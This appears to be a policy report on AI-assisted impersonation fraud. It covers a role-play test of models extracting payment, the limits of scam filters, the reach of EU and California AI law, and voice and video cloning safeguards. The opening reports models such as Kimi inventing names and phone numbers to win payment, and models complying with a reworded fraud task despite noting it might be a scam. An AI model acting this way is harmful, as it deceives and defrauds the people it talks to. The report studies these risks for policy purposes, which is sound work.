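Compressed to four bits each, Qwen3.8-27B's 27 billion parameters would take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. Qwen obtained payment almost exactly as often as GPT-6.1, at a cost of less than half a cent per payment. The lowest scores in the table reflect how the models responded to the request more than their ability, because Grok refused every time and Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery.

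The guarded buyer wanted to know who the seller was. Kimi often responded by inventing a name or telephone number, and the buyer paid in all 16 conversations in which Kimi gave a number. Impersonation fraudsters do something close to this, and the models that invented identities most readily were open-weight. Qwen, the smallest model, did it much less successfully, so it may be a poor choice against suspicious people. However, GPT-6.1 did no better with the guarded buyer, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

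Squire says these rates do not carry over to human victims. The buyers had instructions to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met, and they knew they were in a simulation. Each model also played both sides, which is a particular problem when comparing large and small models, because Qwen may have done well partly by facing a gullible Qwen buyer. The test would be fairer if every seller faced the same buyer.

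The instructions also never called the arrangement a scam or said that the furniture would not arrive, so a model could treat the fee as an honest charge. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the model playing the seller had written that the arrangement might be a scam, sometimes then claiming that it did intend to deliver. A real fraudster could describe the task just as innocently. In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues had likewise found that their model refused an openly deceptive request but accepted a reworded one.

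Safeguards that look for suspicious messages have similar trouble. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through text filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a supposed tax official made threats, so its failure was specific to scams that sound friendly. The OpenAI and Google filters, which look mainly for abusive language, flagged none of the tax scams either.

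A small open-weight model is probably enough for short text scams. Translating messages and drafting replies from a chat history are no harder, and CallFlow's use of GPT-4o-mini suggests that a simple telephone script does not need a frontier model either. It is less clear whether a small model is enough for researching an executive accurately, sustaining a month-long relationship without human supervision, or carrying out a fraud in which the agent must also operate a bank's website. These tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake that ends the fraud, so a stronger model may be worth paying for.

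Fraudsters who could manage with an open-weight model may still prefer ChatGPT because it is easy to use and doesn't need a powerful computer. Fear of government surveillance also led bosses in the scam compounds to tell workers to avoid Chinese models, although a downloaded model can run without sending anything to its developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operations already use different models for different steps. If such a group lost its ChatGPT accounts, it could move the translation or the scripts to a downloaded model.

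## Which models the frontier frameworks and laws cover

OpenAI can close a scammer's account because its terms of use cover every model it hosts. The duties that come with a hazard category, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, apply to far fewer models. They apply only if the rules cover the developer, the model was trained with enough compute, it can perform a wide enough range of tasks, and the harm in question is severe enough.

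The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the EU thresholds. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. This section takes the wording of the Californian statute from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws.

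The AI Act places fairly light duties on providers of all general-purpose models, but only providers of models "with systemic risk" must assess and limit the dangers.

| Gate | EU: general-purpose model | EU: systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who places the model on the EU market | The same | Anyone who trains a frontier model, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
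| Training compute | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Generality | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Must already be general-purpose | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks |
| Severity of harm | No test | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from one incident |

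### Who made the model

The EU rules apply to a "provider", meaning a person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away, as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. Alibaba and Zyphra, whose voice cloners anyone can download, would therefore probably count as providers, though a hobbyist who posts a face-swapping program might not.

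California's test is narrower. The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Smaller ones have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so Alibaba's revenue, which is far above $500 million, would not bring its voice cloner under the law.

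Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law identified the largest developers by their use of compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment uses revenue instead, which narrows the group with the most duties.

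All these duties fall on developers, so a fraudster who only runs a downloaded program has none of them. Ordinary criminal law already forbids the fraud itself.

### How much compute a voice cloner needs

The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The European Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

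For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula also roughly holds for voice cloners that are language models, such as VALL-E.

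Take a cloner with 0.5 billion parameters and 100,000 hours of training audio, at 50 tokens per second. The audio lasts 360 million seconds, which makes 18 billion tokens. One pass through it requires

6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 1,850 times below 10²³. If the developer trained on the same audio a hundred times, the total would still be about 18 times below 10²³.

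Current cloners train on much more audio. The next table applies the formula to two of them and to a hypothetical cloner that combines the size and training audio of ZONOS2 with the 75 frames per second of VALL-E's codec. The figures are rough estimates that assume a single pass through the audio and leave out text tokens and codec training.

| Cloner | Parameters | Hours of audio | Tokens or frames per second | Estimated compute | Distance below 10²³ |
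|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 billion | 100,000 | 50 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,850 times |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 0.1 billion active | 6.1 million | 15 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 500 times |
| Qwen3-TTS (large) | 1.7 billion | 5 million | 12.5 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 44 times |
| Hypothetical large cloner | 8 billion | 6 million | 75 | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.3 times |

The hypothetical cloner would cross the EU's lower threshold on its second pass through the audio, so a big enough voice cloner could cross it without any other training. The higher thresholds are much harder to reach. At 15 frames per second, an 8-billion-parameter cloner would need about 39 billion hours of speech to reach California's 10²⁶ threshold, more than 6,000 times as much as Zyphra used for ZONOS3-Mini.

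Image generators reach 10²³ FLOP at a smaller size. The European Commission estimates that one with only a billion parameters took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It gets this figure by multiplying 200,000 chip-hours by half of each chip's peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second.

### Counting the language model underneath

The estimates for voice cloners leave out any training done before the speech training. This greatly lowers the estimate for Qwen3-TTS, which the Qwen team built on its existing text models.

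The Commission's examples include two unnamed language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, the same sizes as the two versions of Qwen3-TTS. Their developer trained both on 36 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 3.7 × 10²³ for the larger, so both exceed the EU's lower threshold before any speech training.

If the large version of Qwen3-TTS started from a model like the second of these, its total would rise from 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1/44 of the threshold, to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Speech training would make up only 0.6% of that total. The proportional increase would be even greater for the cloner in the worked example, since training a language model of the same size on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as the speech training.

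Whether the base model's training compute counts depends on the threshold and on who trained the base model. For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines require providers to include the compute used to train any existing weights they build into a model. For the 10²³ threshold, the guidelines refer to compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters, which could include the base model's compute, but the wording is less clear.

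The Commission also treats whatever a provider does after its own large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, Qwen3-TTS might be a later stage of Qwen3 rather than a new model. Another company that downloaded Qwen3 and turned it into an identical cloner would be modifying somebody else's model. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that such a company becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Speech training that added 0.6% would be far below that threshold, so two identical cloners could have a different legal status.

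Under California's simpler rule, the developer adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes it makes. A voice cloner that totals 3.7 × 10²³ operations, including its base model, would be at about 1/270 of California's threshold and 1/27 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Counting the base model therefore matters only for the EU's lower threshold.

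### How general the model is

The EU's generality test makes training compute largely irrelevant for a model that only generates speech. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. The Commission makes an exception for a model that meets these criteria but can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

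One example in the guidelines is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, to generate speech from text. It is not a general-purpose model if that is all it can do competently. The guidelines treat models that only transcribe speech or generate music the same way. The example does not mention imitating a particular person, but a voice cloner performs the same task with a recording as an extra input, so the same exception would very probably apply.

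The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes them useful for many tasks. The exception follows from this reasoning, since a voice cloner only reads out words that someone else has written. Basing the exception on what a model can do also avoids having to define voice cloners by their architecture.

The guidelines do not cover a classic face swapper, however much compute its training used, because it changes the face in existing video and does not generate images or video from text. Their closest example to lip-syncing is a model that fills in damaged or missing parts of a picture, which they also exclude if it can do little else.

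Text-to-video generators are more likely to be covered, because the Commission accepts that they can produce a wide enough range of material to count as general-purpose. But someone who adds voice cloning to one after its release, as Mikheev and colleagues did, would probably use far less than a third of the original compute and so would not become a provider.

Under the same exception, a model below 10²³ can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, but not merely because it is dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below 10²⁵, but only if the model is general-purpose. It therefore could not use this power against a narrow voice cloner, however widely fraudsters used it.

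Under SB 53, a frontier model must be a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A voice cloner trained on millions of hours of varied speech might meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second because it was designed to produce only speech.

Even if a voice cloner counted as a general-purpose model in the EU, its developer would not have to test whether it helped fraudsters. The lower level of obligations requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation. The AI Act's labelling duties for generated content do not depend on these thresholds.

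### How severe the harm must be

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretense, which means lying to persuade people to hand over their property. Impersonation fraud fits that description. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill repeats the clause word for word.

The clause has two demanding conditions. First, the frontier model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in property losses or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Reaching $1 billion would take about 39 thefts the size of Arup's, or nearly eight schemes like the $129 million one that US prosecutors described in November 2026. Losses from all the complaints to the FBI in 2025 that mentioned AI, across every type of crime, totaled $893 million.

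A long automated campaign might reach the billion-dollar total. At the average loss for business email compromise in the FBI's figures, that would take about 8,100 thefts. It is uncertain whether a court would treat thousands of separate thefts by one AI agent as a single incident, because the statute does not define the phrase. The definition also covers foreseeable risks, so a developer cannot ignore automated fraud on the grounds that it has not yet caused losses that large.

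The second condition requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Most known uses of AI in fraud would not meet it. Workers in scam compounds decide which of a chatbot's suggestions to send, and CallFlow let a manager listen to the calls its voice agent made. An agent that found victims, called them and collected the money without anyone supervising it would be closer to what the clause describes.

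The law is stricter about weapons than about theft. A frontier model that gives a person expert-level help to make a biological weapon can meet the definition even if the person does everything else. For theft, the model itself has to do something that would count as theft if a human did it. A model that wrote a script for a human fraudster would therefore fall outside the theft clause, even if the fraudster used the script to steal $2 billion.

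SB 53 also excludes cases in which other software was involved and the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a gang might use a frontier model to translate a few emails, then steal money with a fake video made by another program. The model's developer could reasonably argue that the translation did not materially contribute to the theft, particularly since a small downloadable model could have done it.

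The EU's AI Act sets no minimum loss for a systemic risk. It defines one as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, because of either a model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public security or fundamental rights. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Fraud against many thousands of people could plausibly meet this part of the definition.

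However, a systemic risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much AI-assisted fraud doesn't require such capabilities, as CallFlow's use of GPT-4o-mini suggests. A provider could therefore argue that ordinary models also pose the risk of scripted scams. That argument would be much weaker for a fraud that only an advanced agent could carry out, such as impersonating hundreds of executives at once and operating their companies' payment systems.

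A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can also try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply evidence, such as test results, and the European Commission decides. Safeguards do not count in its favour at this stage. For example, a provider could not avoid the systemic-risk duties by showing that its model refuses to write scam messages, though it could later include those refusals in its plan to reduce the risk.

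### Company frameworks and models below 10²⁶

A company's framework applies only to models the company develops, so it does not cover a voice-cloning tool released by another company, such as Zyphra, or posted online by an anonymous programmer.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their frontier models and their approach to catastrophic risk. Developers can choose to cover smaller models or other dangers, and Meta's framework includes a threshold related to scams. But the law only requires them to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some of the most capable models may now be below that level.

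In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes a further remark that many had used "considerably less" and adds that Anthropic staff had confirmed that the figures include training after pretraining.

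Anthropic did not say which models were below the threshold. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several versions of Opus used fewer. He is an outsider, but his estimate is consistent with Kaplan's statement. If he is right, SB 53 leaves out some models from families that fraudsters have used, since the fraud cases in Anthropic's misuse report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

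A Claude model below SB 53's compute threshold would not be a frontier model under that law, however capable it was. Anthropic could still apply its framework to the model voluntarily, and it would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. The EU would probably treat the same model differently. EU law presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of that compute, and a model that matches the abilities of the most advanced models can count as posing systemic risk whatever its compute.

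California's legislators expected their definition of a frontier model to become outdated. They noted in the statute that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that this might require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. A compute threshold lets developers tell in advance fairly well, but it is harder for outsiders to check, since they typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used.

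A lower compute threshold would bring more chatbots under the law, but not voice cloners, because the definition would still require a foundation model. Pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan was discussing, would also miss voice cloners. It measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It would be a poor measure of a voice cloner's abilities, because a cloner could imitate a finance director perfectly without being able to predict text.

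## General-purpose models that can clone a voice or face

The European and Californian rules both distinguish models that do one thing from models that do many, and a program that only reads text aloud in a chosen voice is the first kind. Some products from the largest AI companies are harder to classify. A chatbot that listens and speaks may be able to imitate the voice of the person talking to it. A video generator that can put a cat from a photograph into a new scene can, in principle, do the same with a person.

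The companies that make these products also publish frontier frameworks, but with one partial exception, they have used product rules rather than those frameworks to deal with impersonation.

### How a speech model picks up a voice

Older voice assistants, like the automated caller ViKing, gave the language model only a transcript, so no later component could copy the user's voice.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o, released the same year, as a single neural network that takes in and produces text, sound and images. Like other language models, it predicts each piece of its output from everything before it. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person.

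When a model of this kind speaks, it is continuing a sequence that already contains several voices. Roughly, it estimates

p(next piece of sound | sample of the assigned voice, the user's speech, the conversation so far)

The user's speech comes before the model's reply, just as the three-second sample comes before VALL-E's output. A model that has learned from recordings that a voice tends to continue may therefore reply in the user's voice instead of its own. During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. OpenAI did not give a cause, but this mechanism would explain it.

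GPT-4o's normal voice depends on the same ability to imitate voices. OpenAI put a sample of an approved voice in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and trained the model on ideal replies spoken in that voice. OpenAI therefore could not simply remove the ability, so it had to control which sample the model imitated.

### OpenAI's check on the output

The training made GPT-4o likely, but not certain, to keep to its assigned voice. OpenAI therefore added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and cuts it off if the speaker does not match the chosen preset voice.

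In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, a recall of 1.0. The test material included other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. About one alarm in 25 was false in English (a precision of 0.96) and one in 20 in other languages (0.95).

Precision depends on the share of test conversations that contain real deviations, which OpenAI did not publish. If half of 2,000 test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms among the 1,000 normal conversations. At that false-alarm rate, if only one conversation in a thousand contained a wrong voice in ordinary use, the classifier would interrupt about 42 normal conversations for each real deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that it was ending more non-English conversations than necessary.

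The result is still much better than those of the deepfake detectors Mao and colleagues tested, but the tasks are very different. A bank's detector has to work on unknown callers who use unknown programs, while OpenAI's classifier only has to check whether the model's voice matches the expected one. OpenAI can also run the classifier on every conversation because the model stays on OpenAI's servers.

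A check on the speaker's identity does not stop a fraudster who is content to use an approved voice, as CallFlow's developer was content to use a ready-made one. OpenAI has to detect such fraud from the content of the model's speech or from how a customer uses the model.

### Cloning models that developers held back

OpenAI had a dedicated voice cloner before GPT-4o. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that Voice Engine produced the six preset voices in the company's text-to-speech service from 15-second samples recorded by actors. In March 2024, OpenAI let a small group of trusted partners, but not the public, create custom voices, partly to encourage others to stop using voices as proof of identity.

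The Decoder later reported that GPT-4o's broader abilities seemed to have replaced Voice Engine, but for a while developers using OpenAI's newer speech models were still restricted to the company's preset voices.

By October 2026, OpenAI was selling voice cloning to "eligible customers", who have to apply through its sales team. According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers submit a voice sample of no more than 60 seconds and a separate recording in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent. The voices in the two recordings must match, and an organisation can create at most 20 voices. The guide gives no error rate for the matching, so outsiders can't tell how often the check accepts the wrong person.

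These cloned voices also work with GPT-Live, the family of models that has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026. A customer can have a general-purpose assistant hold a live conversation in a particular person's voice, with that person's recorded consent. Any customer of OpenAI's developer service can also create a voice from a written description, without a recording. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person, and words like "warm" and "mid-range" would in any case be a poor way to copy a particular person's voice.

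Microsoft was stricter with VALL-E 2. When it published the research in 2024, it said it had no plans to put the system in a product or release it to the public. That kept one very good voice cloner away from fraudsters, but the method was public. By 2026, anyone could download Qwen3-TTS, so withholding VALL-E 2 delayed public access to this kind of voice cloning by less than two years.

### Video generators and real people

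OpenAI's Sora 2, launched in September 2025, generated video with synchronised sound. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users at launch could not turn one video into another or request public figures by name, and OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature called cameo. It also ran classifiers meant to stop some fraudulent uses.

OpenAI tested these safeguards with thousands of hostile prompts and published the share of unsafe videos they blocked, which ranged from 95.1% for violence to 99.7% for self-harm. The results have no category for fraud or impersonation and include likeness only in connection with sexual content, so the card contains no evidence of how well OpenAI kept people from using Sora 2 to impersonate an executive.

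In March 2026, OpenAI relaxed its rule on real people to let users animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that they had consent, according to SecurityBrief UK. This is a much weaker safeguard than an opt-in by the person shown, since a fraudster can lie about having consent. However, OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than cameos and watermarked them whenever users shared them, which would prevent most attempts to pass one off as a real call.

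The policy was tested only briefly, because OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company planned to end developers' access on 24 September. OpenAI's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* attributes the closure to focus and demand for compute rather than impersonation, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) likewise reports that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power.

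In May 2025, Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reported that the video generator could make deepfakes, but that they were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools. This is close to a measurement of marginal risk, but the card doesn't name the tools or give any scores. The finding is also 18 months old, a long time in video generation. Google published a newer version, Veo 3.1 Lite, in April 2026, but its card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to Veo 3 for the design and training data.

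A month later Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts text, images, sound and video and produces video with sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes it as combining Gemini's intelligence with the company's media generators. The model can change what people say in existing footage, much as police believed the Arup fraudsters had done. Google restricted this ability at launch while it worked out how to offer it safely.

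Users can still appear in Omni's videos through an avatar that looks and sounds like them. To create one, they have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. This requirement presumably makes it harder to submit an old interview with somebody else. *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Vids, Google's video editor, restricts each avatar to the account holder's own likeness.

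Google also filters famous faces. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company complains that it could not generate videos of an artist who had signed a licence with it. The filter is evidently strict with celebrities, who appear in many fake investment advertisements. Whether it would recognise the finance chief of a private company, whose face few outsiders know, is less clear.

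Such filters are needed because imitating a face is part of a more general skill. Google's developer guide shows how to supply pictures of a cat and some yarn and get a video of that cat playing with that yarn. A model that gets better at preserving the cat's appearance will also get better at preserving a person's. Google improved this ability in November 2026 with Omni 1.2 Flash, which follows reference material more closely and produces more natural speech, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced that the model also makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less.

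### Open-weight families that include a cloner

Alibaba's downloadable Qwen family includes text models and a voice cloner, Qwen3-TTS, as separate programs, whereas GPT-Live both holds the conversation and speaks. A fraudster could connect a Qwen text model to Qwen3-TTS, much as CallFlow's developer connected components from different companies.

GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time and can follow an interruption. A chain of separate programs would probably be clumsier, because it usually waits for the other person to finish. This would make little difference for a recorded message or a short scripted call.

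Mikheev and colleagues' experiment suggests that open video generators are developing in the same way. A developer could test its video model before release, find that it cannot clone anyone and publish it in good faith, and somebody else could add the ability afterwards.

Once people download a model, its developer can't enforce safeguards like OpenAI's output classifier or Google's avatar checks. A hazard category could therefore affect an open-weight voice cloner only before release, by giving the developer a reason to withhold the weights or weaken the model's ability to copy a voice.

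### Product rules and hazard categories

The table shows where each developer dealt with impersonation.

| Product | Main control on imitation | Where the developer dealt with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (2024) | Only a few partners could clone voices | Decision about access |
| VALL-E 2 (2024) | No public release | Decision about a research project |
| GPT-4o voice (2024) | Preset voices and an output check | System-card tests, separate from the framework's categories |
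| Sora (2024) | Filters on likeness, watermarks and metadata | Named under the framework's persuasion category, then handled by product rules |
| Sora 2 (2025) | Opt-in by the person shown | Product policy and system card |
| Veo 3 (2025) | Filters and an invisible watermark | Model-card comparison with dedicated tools |
| Gemini Omni Flash (2026) | Avatars of oneself only; speech editing withheld | Content-safety tests |
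| GPT-Live (2026) | Consent recording for cloned voices | Testing by red teams, outside the framework's categories |
| Qwen3-TTS (2026) | None that survives a download | Not applicable after release |

The first Sora is the partial exception. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then had four hazard categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) lists impersonation and social engineering as persuasion risks, but its section on the framework gives them no risk level and refers instead to filters on public figures, watermarks and similar measures. The persuasion category covered the risk, but it does not appear to have led OpenAI to do anything that ordinary product policy would not have required.

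Four months earlier, OpenAI had applied the same category to GPT-4o's voice in a way that did not cover impersonation. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states to see whether the voice could change their political preferences. Audio clips from the model had 78% of the effect of clips made by humans, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of talking to a person, so OpenAI rated the voice as low risk. But a voice that can't change someone's political preferences could still sound exactly like a member of their family. OpenAI assessed unauthorised voice generation elsewhere in the card, where it mentioned fraud.

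By July 2026, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists only biological and chemical risk, AI self-improvement and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-Live on its own could not plausibly reach the "High" level in any of them. Red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, tested GPT-Live for impersonation, scams and voice cloning before OpenAI added its outer safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model complied with its policies on cloning and impersonation "by default", but does not report how many attempts the testers made.

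Google's model card for Gemini Omni covers deliberate misuse in general terms, under content safety. A PDF version, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026), links to a frontier framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, but gives no framework results for Omni.

Product policy is not necessarily worse than a frontier AI framework. GPT-4o's output check was a well-targeted safeguard with published results, even though no hazard category required it. But a company can change product policy whenever it likes. OpenAI replaced an opt-in with a user's declaration in under six months, without first having to show that the risk had fallen.

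### Are the two kinds of model merging?

There is good evidence that general-purpose models are replacing specialized voice and video models. GPT-4o apparently made Voice Engine redundant, and Google says that Omni will replace Veo in the Gemini app. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists Veo under "Specialized models" and Omni beside the main Gemini models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the family will later produce images and audio as well as video.

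If this continues, the best voice cloner may eventually be a frontier model. Its developer would already have to assess it under a frontier framework and could add impersonation to the tests, so lawmakers would not need a separate definition of a cloning tool.

A framework can cover a model without covering everything the model does. GPT-Live went through OpenAI's framework review, but cloning did not affect the outcome because none of the framework's categories concerned it. Building cloning into a general-purpose model puts it in a system that is already tested under a framework, but someone still has to decide to test for cloning.

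Voice models and general-purpose models are also less fully merged than they appear in products. OpenAI writes that GPT-Live, which produces the voice, is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of its text models, and hands complex work to other models. If developers keep building assistants this way, a rule based on training compute or general ability could cover the stronger model but miss the one that produces the voice.

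A more pessimistic reading is that the leading companies will restrict cloning in their best models while equivalent tools remain free to download. This is already fairly accurate for plain voice cloning. OpenAI requires a sales contract and recorded consent, but anyone can use Qwen3-TTS without either. Refusals by ChatGPT or Gemini may still stop careless fraudsters, but they can't do much to stop a gang that has one technically competent member.

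Nobody has published a test comparing the leading closed models with the open cloners on the same voices, so claims that they are equivalent should be treated with caution. The general-purpose models are most likely to be ahead in live conversation. A developer testing for impersonation would learn most by measuring how well its model can stay in character, in a cloned voice, through interruptions and unexpected questions. It would learn little from testing whether the model can copy a voice, since a phone can already do that.

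## Whether a hazard category can capture the risk

A hazard category might "capture" impersonation fraud in any of three senses. Adding the category would name the risk, which gives somebody at the AI company a reason to look for it. It might also let the company measure how much its models add to what fraudsters can already do. Finally, it might reduce the amount of money victims lose, though a company can name and measure the risk without reducing those losses.

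Researchers can name a risk without a frontier framework. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) lists 82 risks from voice generation, based on 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. The list covers harm to voice actors as well as fraud. Developers could use it as a checklist, but they are not obliged to.

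### Fraud in Meta's framework

Meta's framework is a good test case because it has named fraud since its first version. In February 2025, it listed widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams" (Cyber 3) as one of three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity (Meta, 2025). In this scenario, a model runs a whole romance-baiting operation, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals pay for such services on the black market.

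Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that document in April 2026. It kept the outcome, added extortion and listed impersonation among the examples. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new framework applies to Meta's frontier models whether they are open-weight, available through controlled access or closed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that Meta was still using Cyber 3 in July, when it assessed the model behind its Meta AI assistant.

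Meta's framework mentions impersonation but not cloned voices or faces. Its two examples of abilities that would enable large-scale fraud are moving money through long chains of accounts with little human help, and creating and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts. Meta could read the fraud outcome broadly enough to cover cloning, since the scenario includes generated "scam content". The framework also calls for a new safety report when a change such as added speech output materially increases a model's abilities in one of the areas it covers.

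A harm has to meet four criteria to qualify as a catastrophic outcome. The table applies them to a single deepfake theft and to automated fraud on a very large scale. The judgements in the last two columns are not Meta's.

| Criterion | What it requires | A theft like Arup's | Mass automated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path to the harm that testers can simulate | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | No | Possibly |
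| Net new | Criminals could not do it at that scale or cost with existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Probably not | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate effects, or no feasible remedy | Partly, since banks recover some stolen money | Doubtful, since losses would build up over time |

In 2025, Meta's "net new" criterion excluded harms that criminals could already cause with existing tools, which would include every chatbot and voice cloner then available. The 2026 version excludes only harms they could cause with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, so fraud that already relies on chatbots can count as new. Read literally, the criterion still excludes fraud that needs only a specialised generator, because a voice cloner is an existing tool and is not general-purpose AI.

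Meta also loosened the required link between the model and the harm. Under the 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious risk level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Hardly any model could meet that standard for fraud, because fraudsters could usually use a rival's model instead. Under the 2026 framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor. This standard is more realistic, but fraudsters can often replace a model that meets it, so meeting it would not show that restricting the model would prevent any fraud.

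### A conversation test without a voice

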